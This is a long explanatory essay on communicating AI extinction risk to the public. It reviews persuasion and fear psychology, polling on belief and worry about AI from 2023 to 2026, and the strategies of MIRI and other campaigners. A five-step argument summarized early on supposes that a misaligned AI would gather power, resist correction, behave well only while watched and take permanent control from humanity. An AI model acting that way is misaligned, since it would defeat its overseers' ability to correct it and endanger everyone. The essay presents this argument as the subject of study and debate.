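# Communicating AI risk to the public: persuading people that the argument is sound and making them worry

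## Accepting an argument and worrying about what it says

AI risk communication means explaining to the public how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. Scientists, campaign groups, journalists and some AI developers all do it. Much of the dispute about how to do it concerns extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. People who give this warning usually want listeners to find the argument credible and to care enough to act. These responses have different causes, so a message can produce one without the other.

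A schoolteacher who has heard a long interview with an AI researcher may tell a pollster that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, even though she has not thought about the subject for a month. Pollsters meet many people like her, and she is neither lying nor confused. Her estimate answers only one of at least five questions the pollster could have asked.

| What a survey might measure | A question that measures it | The teacher's answer |
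|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Is the argument sound, or the danger real and likely enough to matter? | Yes |
| Perceived risk | How likely is it, and how bad would it be? | 10 percent, and about as bad as anything could be |
| Worry | How often does it make you uneasy in daily life? | Hardly ever |
| Salience | Which problems matter most? | Housing costs, then health care |
| Willingness to act | Would you sign a petition, call a politician, change your vote? | The petition, perhaps |

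Accepting the argument for AI risk is easy to confuse with perceiving a risk. Two colleagues might both put the risk at 10 percent, though only one of them accepts the argument and the other thinks a guess like that is too flimsy to bother anyone with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) defines salience as an issue's place among the problems that the public thinks important. Someone can worry about AI a good deal and still rank it sixth, because five other things worry her more. Her willingness to act depends partly on a separate belief about what her action would achieve.

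Acceptance and worry can occur in any combination. The teacher accepts the argument and is unworried. A programmer who has followed the debate for years might accept it and lie awake over it. An economist who expects developers to find and fix dangerous systems, as carmakers fix dangerous cars, rejects the argument and is unworried. Another man calls the argument science fiction but is still frightened by every video of a humanoid robot. His reaction resembles that of people with anxiety disorders, who typically know that there is little to fear in the situations they dread, as Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) point out in *Risk as Feelings*.

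Worry is also always about something in particular. Suppose a mother worries about the hours her son spends with a chatbot but thinks talk of extinction is nonsense. On extinction, she belongs in the same group as the economist.

### What there is to accept

Those who take extinction risk seriously disagree about the details, but the public version of their case usually has about five steps.

1. Companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and they will probably succeed. That work includes AI research, so each generation of systems could speed up the building of the next (the field calls this recursive self-improvement).
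2. Developers do not write a system's goals into it line by line. They train it by reinforcing the behaviour they like, and they have no reliable way to check what the trained system is aiming at. A very capable system may therefore pursue something that nobody intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to reach once somebody has hit the off switch. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather power, resist correction and behave well while people are watching.
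4. A system far more capable than people could succeed at this. Humanity would lose control for good, and might die out as the system put the land and energy that people need to other uses.
5. Companies and governments are racing one another, so they are unlikely to wait until someone has solved the problem in step 2. Since nobody gets a second try after step 4, the precautions have to come first.

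Steps 1 to 4 are claims about what will happen, each conditional on the ones before it, and a listener can assign a probability to each. Suppose the teacher gives step 1 a probability of 80 percent and steps 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 50 percent each. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is her 10 percent. She can find every step of the argument reasonable and still expect that the outcome it describes won't happen. Step 5 makes a 10 percent chance a reason to do something now.

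Sceptics reject different steps in the argument. Some doubt that such AI will be built. Others think that training will produce goals that are good enough, or that developers will catch failures while they are small. Some argue that an AI would not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it, and others that people, institutions and other AI systems would stop one that tried.

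The argument for AI risk is a chain of reasoning about things no listener has lived through, with no photographs or survivors to support it. Trippenbach and colleagues call the risks of an AI takeover unprecedented and quite abstract, and argue that accepting them feels like a leap of faith to most people. Psychologists developed their theories of persuasion and fear by studying other subjects, mostly disease, accidents and pollution, so any conclusion about AI drawn from those theories is an inference.

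### What makes people accept a message

Understanding an argument is different from accepting it, and an early experiment at Yale separated the two. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Students read the same articles, but with different sources named at the end. Some believed that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class had rated trustworthy. Others believed that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which about 1 percent had rated trustworthy.

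The students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, answering 84 percent and 81.5 percent of quiz questions correctly. But their opinions changed more when they trusted the source. Net of shifts in the opposite direction, opinions moved toward the article's conclusion in 23 percent of cases when the article was attributed to a trusted source and in 6.6 percent when it was attributed to a distrusted one. Hovland and Weiss described the distrustful reader's attitude as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it."

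Four weeks later the gap had almost closed. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, presumably because readers no longer connected the claim with the person who made it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. According to the online text *Persuasion and Attitude Change*, it later proved hard to reproduce, so the immediate difference is the safer finding. But that finding comes from only 61 students, and on one of the four topics the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive.

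By this account, a listener could recite all five steps of the extinction argument and still reject it because she thinks the speaker is after money or attention. Hovland's group later divided credibility into expertness and trustworthiness, and someone warning about AI can have one without seeming to have the other. An executive at an AI company, for example, knows the technology but also has something to sell. However, Hovland and Weiss measured opinions and did not ask whether anyone was alarmed about submarines.

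How much the speaker matters depends on how hard the listener thinks about the message. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person weighs the arguments against what she already knows. On the peripheral route, she relies on a shortcut, such as the speaker's reputation, the number of arguments or a pleasant feeling. Most cases fall between the two. Careful thought takes motivation, such as a personal stake in the issue, and ability, which includes knowing enough to judge the arguments and being able to concentrate. If she lacks either, she is more likely to rely on shortcuts. Petty and Cacioppo compare someone who does this to a student who has not learned the material and picks "b" because the last two answers were "c". The student may be thinking hard, but about how tests work in general rather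 than about the question.

Few people know enough to test step 2 or step 3 of the extinction argument, and nothing in it bears on what they have to do this week. Petty and Cacioppo would therefore expect most listeners to judge it by a shortcut, such as whether famous scientists believe it or whether it sounds like a film. They also hold that opinions people reach by weighing arguments last longer, stand up better to counterargument and predict behaviour better. If the teacher worked through the steps to reach her 10 percent, it should last and affect what she does, but if she took it from the interviewer's respectful tone, the next confident guest can change her mind.

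*Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that last expectation. Its experiment, with 1,435 participants, used articles on what climate change will do to Miami. Some articles explained how scientists had reached their findings, and others relied on the authority of experts. The explanations did more than the expert testimony to increase acceptance of the message, but not to increase support for policy. Kim also objects that Petty and Cacioppo define the quality of an argument loosely, since it depends on what the audience finds persuasive. Campaign planners therefore cannot tell from the model whether the five steps are strong arguments until an audience has heard them.

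### What makes people worry

Loewenstein and colleagues propose that people judge a risk and react to it emotionally at the same time. The judgement depends mainly on how likely and how severe the outcome is. The emotional reaction also depends on likelihood and severity, but to a different degree, and on factors that should matter little in a careful estimate.

The difference is clearest in how people respond to probability. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, volunteers waited for an electric shock after learning how strong and how likely it was. Stronger expected shocks aroused them more, but the probability made no difference unless it was zero. In another study covered by the review, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid something unpleasant. To avoid losing $20, they would pay $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18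 when it was 99 percent. To avoid a brief, painful shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1 percent and $10 when it was 99 percent.

If worry about AI works like this, persuading the teacher to raise her estimate from 10 percent to 20 will make her little more worried. A person with a frightening picture in her head may also be about as afraid at 1 percent as at 50, so strong worry is poor evidence that someone thinks a catastrophe is likely.

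Fear does depend on how vividly people picture the harm. People offered to pay more for flight insurance against death from "terrorist acts" than against death from "all possible causes", which include terrorism. Experience matters too. People who have been in a flood, or know someone who has, are more likely to insure against one, even after researchers control for how probable they think another flood is. Fear also grows as an event gets closer. In a study by Ned Welch, nine students agreed to tell a joke in front of their class a week later for a dollar, and six of them backed out when the time came. None of the 49 who had refused changed their minds. Evolution also seems to have prepared people to fear some things more readily than others. A caged snake frightens visitors even though they know it cannot reach them, while people barely fear cars and cigarettes despite knowing how many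 deaths they cause.

An AI takeover scores badly on all of these. People have no settled image or experience of it, it has no date, and our ancestors faced nothing like it. The theory of Loewenstein and colleagues therefore fits the teacher almost exactly. They make a similar point about global warming and radon, where precautions may require more public fear than exists. However, much of the evidence comes from shocks a few minutes away and modest sums of money, so applying it to human extinction is a large extrapolation.

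Feelings also affect how people judge risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote with Ellen Peters in *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) that people handle risk partly by analysis and partly by instinctive reaction. Relying on that reaction is called the affect heuristic, "affect" being a quick sense that something is good or bad. Risky activities tend to bring high benefits, since people would not put up with them otherwise, but Loewenstein and colleagues report from Slovic's work that people see whatever they dislike as both dangerous and useless. A teacher who enjoys planning lessons with a chatbot would then tend to judge AI both more useful and safer, before anyone has taken her through step 1.

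Slovic's older research points to a different prediction, that an AI takeover ought to terrify people. He and his collaborators had people rate many hazards on many qualities, and the ratings fell into two clusters. One, dread, covers lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences. The other covers risks that are new, unobservable and slow to show their harm. An AI takeover, as the five steps describe it, belongs near the top of both, beside nuclear reactor accidents. If it doesn't terrify people, the reason may be that they have no picture of it, whereas the people who rated reactor accidents already had a picture of one. The dread cluster also includes the feeling of dread itself, so a high score partly measures fear and cannot fully explain it.

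The consultant Peter Sandman summarized similar observations in a working rule that risk equals hazard plus outrage. Hazard is roughly the danger as an expert would calculate it, and outrage is whatever else makes people upset. According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, Sandman did not mean the plus sign literally but chose addition because he thought lay readers would follow it more easily. AIHA gives the example of people who ignore the risk of driving without a seat belt but protest industrial pollution that endangers them far less. A textbook from BCcampus repeats Sandman's figure of 0.2 for the correlation between how much a risk harms people and how much it upsets them. If that is right, harm accounts for 4 percent of the variation in upset (0.2 squared). However, the figure is a consultant's rule of thumb and deserves less weight than an experimental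 result.

*Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists twelve contrasts between risks that seem safe and risks that seem dangerous, including voluntary versus coerced, familiar versus exotic, fair versus unfair, and controlled by oneself versus controlled by others. Extinction risk from AI has several of the features that make a risk seem dangerous. Hardly anyone outside a few companies chose it, those companies control it, and it also threatens people who do not stand to gain from it. But there is no past disaster to make it memorable, and chatbots make the technology more familiar every month. Sandman's formula thus includes a kind of concern that the work on fear overlooks. Someone who cannot picture an AI takeover may easily picture a company risking her life without asking her. Sandman does not treat outrage as a mistake, and in a column for AIHA's *Avoiding Failures in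 Risk Communications* he advises communicators to reduce it when people overreact to a trivial risk and increase it when they underreact to a serious one.

### When a threat moves people to act

The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain when worry leads people to act and when it doesn't. The model deals with fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by frightening them with a threat. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) extends it to risk messages in general. Suppose the teacher sees an advertisement with two parts. The first warns that within ten years companies may build AI that they cannot control, and that it could kill everyone she loves. The second asks her to call her senator and demand a law against training the most powerful systems until their makers can show that they are safe.

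She first appraises the threat by judging how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach her (susceptibility). If either seems negligible, she stops there and the advertisement has no effect. Witte gives the example of radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials announced that about 80 million households should test for it. Testing was cheap and easy, but hardly anyone responded because people did not believe their own homes were in danger.

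If she does feel threatened, she appraises efficacy, asking whether such a law would work when other countries can build AI too, and whether she, one caller among millions, can do anything to bring it about. If she thinks the answers are good enough, she tries to control the danger, and she calls. If she thinks nothing will help, she controls her fear instead. She may put the subject out of her mind, decide that the advertisement is overblown, or resent it as manipulation. In either case, she reacts more strongly the greater she perceives the threat to be.

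From this comes the model's most awkward consequence for campaigners. Hold efficacy at a middling level and make the threat steadily worse, and people respond more and more until the threat outweighs their confidence. Past that point, which Witte calls the critical point, a scarier message does harm. She proposes a way to find out where an audience stands:

discriminating value = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

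In her worked example, a person answers four questions about threat and four about efficacy on scales from 1 to 7. The threat answers total 22 and the efficacy answers total 7. Subtracting threat from efficacy gives −15, which indicates fear control. If the efficacy total rises to 23 and the threat total stays the same, the difference is +1, and the person should now be expected to act.

The formula is cruder than it looks because Witte standardises both scores before applying it, so each person's answers are measured relative to the rest of the sample. Zero is then close to the middle of the group, and a fair share of any audience will fall on the fear-control side, however hopeful that audience is. Her two pilot studies, which gave students a message about AIDS, produced groups of 20 and 19 in one study and 78 and 67 in the other. She calls the results preliminary.

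Witte uses "message acceptance" to mean a change in attitude, intention or behaviour, which is much more than judging an argument sound. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), she argues that fear leads people to reject the message, while beliefs about threat and efficacy lead them to accept it. Loewenstein and colleagues are more inclined to think that fear moves people to act. They describe patients with damage to the front of the brain who understood a card game and wanted to win, but felt no alarm before drawing from the ruinous decks. The patients kept drawing from those decks and often went bankrupt, though Loewenstein and colleagues concede that other effects of the injury might explain this. If Witte is right, a campaign could work without frightening anyone, provided people believe in the danger and in the remedy.

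In Witte's model, a warning about an abstract, unprecedented danger can fail at either stage. People may never find the threat real enough to appraise further, as with radon, or they may find it real but hopeless. Witte suggests that hazards both dreaded and unknown, such as reactor accidents, tend to combine high threat with low efficacy, though she admits that the match with Slovic's clusters is imperfect. After Chernobyl, a poll near two French nuclear sites found that 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 percent wanted to know what measures would protect them if one happened.

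That leaves two explanations for why the teacher went a month without thinking about AI. She may be indifferent, or she may be avoiding the subject because she sees no way out. A survey that asks only how much she worries would get the same answer in both cases, and Witte warns that avoidance is hard to ask about because people do not know they are doing it. An indifferent listener needs a more convincing account of the threat, but such an account makes things worse for an avoidant one. One way to start telling the two apart is to ask what she thinks anyone could do about the risk. Even if she thinks something can be done, that belief might motivate her less than it does people in Witte's examples, because a condom or a radon test protects the person who uses it, while a call to a senator protects nobody unless many other people call too.

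## What polls show about belief and worry

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and company heads signed it. A few days later the think tank Rethink Priorities showed the sentence to 2,407 American adults. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023) estimates that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. From the same survey, it estimates that 68 percent worried "only a little bit" or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or on society.

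Some people must be in both majorities. If 59 percent agree and 68 percent hardly worry, at least 27 percent do both (59 + 68 − 100), and as many as 59 percent could. Respondents could count any harm as a reason to worry, from a lost job to a faked video, so even fewer presumably worried about extinction in particular.

The respondents had all signed up to take paid surveys on the website Prolific. Elsey and Moss adjusted the answers to match the country in age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. This is standard practice, but it cannot correct for any other differences between these volunteers and the rest of the country.

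Rethink also asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. Thirteen percent of people answered zero. The three averages differ because most answers were low and a minority were very high. Ten people who answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 30, 45, 60 and 90 would produce the same three averages. If the last person said 50 instead of 90, the mean would drop to 22 and the median would stay at 15.

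The same answers therefore let a campaigner say that the average American puts the risk at 26 percent and a sceptic say that the typical American puts it at 1 percent. The answer format also matters, since 66 percent chose "not at all likely" in an earlier Rethink survey that offered words instead of numbers. Still, the public's median was no lower than that of AI researchers, which Elsey and Moss give as around 5 to 10 percent. Lower estimates than the experts' therefore do not explain why most people were calm.

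### Worry since 2023

Rethink repeated the worry question in a larger survey called Pulse. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) had 4,890 respondents, and *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) had about 5,600.

| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | June 2023 | July–Sept 2024 | Feb–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 24% | 19% | 19% |
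| Only a little bit | 44% | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 24% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot, or nearly all the time | 8% | 8% | 14% | 15% |

(Some of the 2023 and 2025 entries come from subtracting the other answers from 100.)

The share of adults who worried at least a fair amount rose from 32 percent in June 2023 to 44 percent in early 2025. Elsey and Moss also calculate that a randomly chosen adult from early 2025 has a 57 percent chance of being more worried than one from June 2023, where 50 percent would mean no change. Nearly all of that rise had happened by the summer of 2024. The same comparison between then and spring 2025 gives 51 percent, and Elsey and Moss suggest that people may have been getting used to the technology.

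The researchers planned a third wave for later in 2025 to see whether worry had levelled off, but no results appear to be public. The best series on daily worry therefore stops well over a year before September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies filled the news.

Other pollsters have since asked about feelings, but in ways that do not extend the series. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to tick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choices were "cautious" (54 percent), "concerned" (47 percent) and "skeptical" (38 percent). In Britain, King's College London (2026) found in April that 41 percent of 2,000 people agreed with the sentence "I am afraid of AI", 14 percent of them strongly. This question does not measure how often people feel afraid.

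### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Far more polls have asked whether AI might end humanity, and their answers vary so much that a single figure is close to useless. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults in October, and 53 percent thought it likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. About seven months later, in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in that time. The two polls sampled different populations and worded the question differently, and some people may take "destroy humanity" to include outcomes short of extinction, such as the ruin of ordinary human life.

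In September 2026 *Politico* asked more than 2,000 adults to rate the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds saw at least a moderate chance. About 17 percent were almost certain, and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Donald Trump's. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) puts the overall figure at 63 percent.

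Both headlines report a probability estimate as an emotion. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported only what people had said. The schoolteacher who gave a 10 percent estimate might well call that a moderate chance, and the other two headlines would then describe her as frightened.

Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure so far, with 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38 percent who were very concerned. Earlier in 2026, only 41 percent had told YouGov they were concerned about the chance that a technology of any kind "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can sensibly say yes to Quinnipiac's "could potentially" and no to YouGov's "will",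 even though YouGov's question covers AI and every other technology. The September warnings also came between the two polls, so nobody can say how much of the 32-point difference was due to wording and how much to news.

In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, though at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and September 2026. The share concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 45 and 44 percent, so the rise was not shared across the political spectrum.

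These questions also don't establish what people have in mind when they say they are concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) does report that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers an October AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast. A person could give all of these answers while thinking mainly of terrorists, or of her job. The answers are good evidence of broad unease about AI, but weaker evidence that people accept the argument about loss of control.

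### How AI ranks against other problems

Asking people to rank problems is a harder test than asking whether they are concerned, because ranking AI higher means ranking something else lower. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to mobilize over AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (Trippenbach et al., 2025), the foundation's report on the survey, says that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems. The low ranking did not come from enthusiasm, since only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The report also cites various polls in which around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

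AI has probably moved up people's lists of concerns since then, at least outside the United States. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 2026 survey by the research firm Public First, in which just over a third of 18,000 people in 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. But this survey and Seismic's do not establish a trend, because Seismic asked about problems in general rather than the years ahead, and only some of the countries were the same.

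American voters still gave AI a very low priority that June. In The Argument's poll, just 6 percent listed it among their two most important issues. This poll is more useful than the others because the magazine published the overlap between the two answers. In all, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two. So roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue (2 ÷ 27), compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked it.

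The "don't care" in the magazine's title is a stronger claim than that. A voter asked to pick two issues might choose prices and health care even if AI is third on her list. She also may not think of an election as the way to deal with AI, particularly if neither party has offered to.

### Disbelief and other priorities

For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their view of the statement. It then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed, and one answer could count under several headings. The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other problems mattered more. The next most common were that AI would not cause extinction (23.4 percent) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6 percent). Smaller groups thought that people would stay in control (8.8 percent), pointed to AI's benefits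 (8.8 percent), thought AI incapable of such harm (5 percent) or brought up science fiction (2.9 percent).

Many of the people with other priorities objected to the statement's comparison. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others named climate change, and respondents below the median age were much more likely than older ones to say that something else should come first (43.3 percent versus 27.8 percent). People who say this may well accept that AI could be catastrophic. They disagree with the signatories about salience, so a campaigner who gave them more evidence that AI can kill everyone would be addressing a point they had not disputed.

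If these 342 people resemble the 26 percent of Americans who disagreed in the June poll, then about 6 percent of the public would volunteer that AI will not cause extinction (0.26 × 0.234), and about 9 percent that other things matter more. Outright disbelief is certainly more common than 6 percent, since 13 percent of the public put the chance of extinction at exactly zero in June. Rethink counted only the reasons people chose to write down, and did not weight the sample. People also do not always know why they disagree, as Rethink concedes, and may come up with a reason when asked.

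### Why the gap exists

Some of the gap may come from how easy it is to agree with a pollster. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) includes a poll from April 2023 in which 4 percent of Americans named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent named nuclear war. Two months later, 59 percent agreed that the risk from AI belonged alongside nuclear war as a global priority. Most of those who agreed very likely did not mean that the two were equally dangerous.

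In 2025 Rethink had 2,818 people rate several statements about AI from −3 to +3. The claim that AI poses a significant danger to humanity averaged 1.2. A claim that harms such as biased algorithms deserve attention ahead of more speculative dangers averaged 1.0, and people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other, even though the second plays down the first. A proposal to speed up AI development averaged −0.3, so respondents were agreeing loosely with criticism of AI rather than with every statement they were shown. The 59 percent is therefore decent evidence that people are generally wary of AI, but poor evidence that so many had weighed the case for extinction and accepted it.

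People may also give percentages that mean little to them. Elsey and Moss warn that respondents may not grasp what their numbers imply, and the experiments on electric shocks suggest that even a number people understand has little effect on their feelings. The 17 percent who told *Politico* they were almost certain are an example. In 2024, only 3 percent worried about AI nearly all the time, which would be strange if one adult in six truly expected everyone to die. The two polls were two years apart, and a few of the 17 percent may have meant only that AI *could* destroy humanity. Even so, it seems more likely that people said "almost certain" to express strong disapproval than that tens of millions expected everyone to die and stayed calm.

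There is better evidence for the effect of distance in time, because pollsters have varied the date. In April 2023, 9 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent thought so within fifty. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 25 percent of Australians saw a risk of extinction within twenty years, up from 20 percent in 2023. Among the Americans who told Rethink that AI was not a threat yet, one recalled writing a research paper on the same danger in 1984, and another said they could not get Siri to transcribe text messages. The staff of The Argument similarly argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives.

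But if distance were the whole explanation, worry should have risen as the technology improved. AI systems became much more capable between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, and worry barely changed. Trippenbach and colleagues would reply that people are bad at imagining exponential growth, so a fast-approaching danger still feels far away. They may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because worry would then depend on how far away the danger feels, and none of these polls measured that.

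People can also see a danger as mainly a threat to others. In a survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 percent called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 percent said so for the average American. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 58 percent of Americans expect AI to be bad for jobs, while 29 percent worry about losing their own job or hours to it. But 30 percent of the people who answered the second question were not working. Among workers, 41 percent were worried, which narrows the gap from 29 percentage points to 17. The remaining gap may be reasonable, since a nurse can expect AI to eliminate many jobs and still expect to keep hers. She can't reason that way about human extinction unless she expects to die before it happens.

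These polls give little direct evidence of the helplessness that leads to avoidance in Witte's model. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) interprets its survey of 18- to 34-year-olds as a sign of fatalism about AI, though its lead result is that 27 percent think they or someone they know lost a job to AI. By contrast, Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 79 percent of voters feel they control technology and 20 percent feel it controls them. Most of them were probably thinking of their phones, and people who can put their phones away may still feel powerless over what AI companies build.

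Quinnipiac's results bear more directly on whether people have given up. In its poll, 91 percent thought it important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People who had given up would have less reason to answer that way, though a person can want a law and have no hope of getting it. Trippenbach and colleagues propose a different kind of avoidance, in which people turn away from any reminder of their own death. That would apply even to someone who thought the problem could be solved, and a poll that asked only about remedies would miss it.

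The last explanation is that many people have reasonably chosen not to dwell on the risk. The teacher may think a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is terrible, sign the petition and support the safety standards, but not spend her evenings worrying, because being miserable would not lower the number. People treat other dangers this way. Someone who locks her door and insures her house has taken burglary seriously, and nobody would think she took it more seriously if she also lay awake. The 86 percent in favour of safety standards fit this explanation, since support for precautions is evidently far more common than frequent worry. They fit a less flattering explanation equally well, because telling a pollster that companies should meet standards takes as little effort as agreeing with the statement did.

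Loose agreement and distance in time are therefore the best-supported explanations, while the choice not to dwell on the subject is plausible but untested. More polls of the same kind would do little to distinguish that choice from avoidance, since both lead people to answer "only a little bit". A poll taken on a single day also can't show whether people's estimates of the risk came before their feelings about it. Someone may be calm because she thinks extinction is unlikely, or she may say "1 percent" because she has noticed that she feels calm. In the second case, persuading her that the argument is sound would also mean changing how she feels.

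## Two views that put the worst danger first: argue it, or make it felt

Campaigners who want to warn the public about extinction first disagree about how to make people worry about the risk as well as believe in it. Some lay out the whole argument and expect concern to follow once people understand it. Others think an argument moves few people until they can picture the danger, so they make films, write scenarios or hold hunger strikes outside an AI company's office.

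### The case for saying all of it

The best-known advocate of plain argument is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that spent about two decades on technical research before it turned to warning people. MIRI says in its *2024 Communications Strategy* that it aims to persuade the major powers to shut down work on the most capable AI systems worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers, but it also wants to reach their advisers and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters.

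Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to stay within the range of opinions that political insiders consider respectable (the "Overton window"). MIRI decided against this, partly because it thinks candour earns trust. It argues that audiences are tired of political messaging and "know when they're being manipulated". It accepts that some people will ignore it for a while if that helps it gain a reputation for straight talk.

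At least one opponent responds to candour as MIRI would hope, by trusting the speaker, but still rejects the argument. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacks groups that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. The writer expresses respect for the honesty of anyone who sincerely fears extinction, but deeply disagrees with them.

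MIRI also thinks people will support a strong enough measure only if they know the reasons for it. Politicians normally trade concessions, and MIRI expects this to weaken any safety law until it does nothing. Legislators who have only heard that AI is risky can't tell which concessions would ruin the law. They need to follow the argument to see, for example, why a halt in a single country would not be enough.

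MIRI's president, Nate Soares, adds that diluted messages win support for the wrong measures. His example in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules that could prevent it. The bill was mild from the start, legislators weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. At the time, Senator Ted Cruz was saying that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance was saying that it would protect big companies from new competitors. Soares concludes that politicians had mistaken a warning about extinction for ordinary industrial regulation. He also thinks they had reason to be suspicious, since someone who believes that everyone may die would hardly ask for annual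 reports.

A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both accounts.

He says the early reactions to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, are better evidence. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and celebrities seldom answered unsolicited emails. The people who did respond had also agreed to look at a book about AI and extinction, which most voters never will. The friend found the endorsements surprising, but pointed out that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

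ControlAI, a campaign group that is equally direct with lawmakers, has briefed more than 300 of them in four countries since November 2024, and over 100 British lawmakers support its campaign. This tests the direct approach more broadly than seven endorsements do. However, politicians risk little by backing a campaign, and ControlAI partly credits the thousands of messages that constituents sent.

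Some of Soares's advice has little to do with the argument. He says that listeners pick up the speaker's attitude, so a person who seems ashamed of believing in the danger will get a worse hearing than one who treats it as obvious. He also suggests asking dismissive people what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Petty and Cacioppo would call both tactics shortcuts. They may well work, but someone persuaded by a confident manner has not learned the reasons, and MIRI's case for candour depends on people learning them.

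### How the book carries its argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. "We do not mean that as hyperbole", they write in a passage that MIRI (2025) reprinted in an appeal for donations.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a free essay from the same institute, gives the reasoning without the stories. It defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people in all capacities, including science, business and war. Its argument follows much the same steps as the usual public case, starting with the claim that AI will not stop at the human level. The essay supports that claim with the example of the board game Go, in which AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals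 to never losing to the strongest within about a year.
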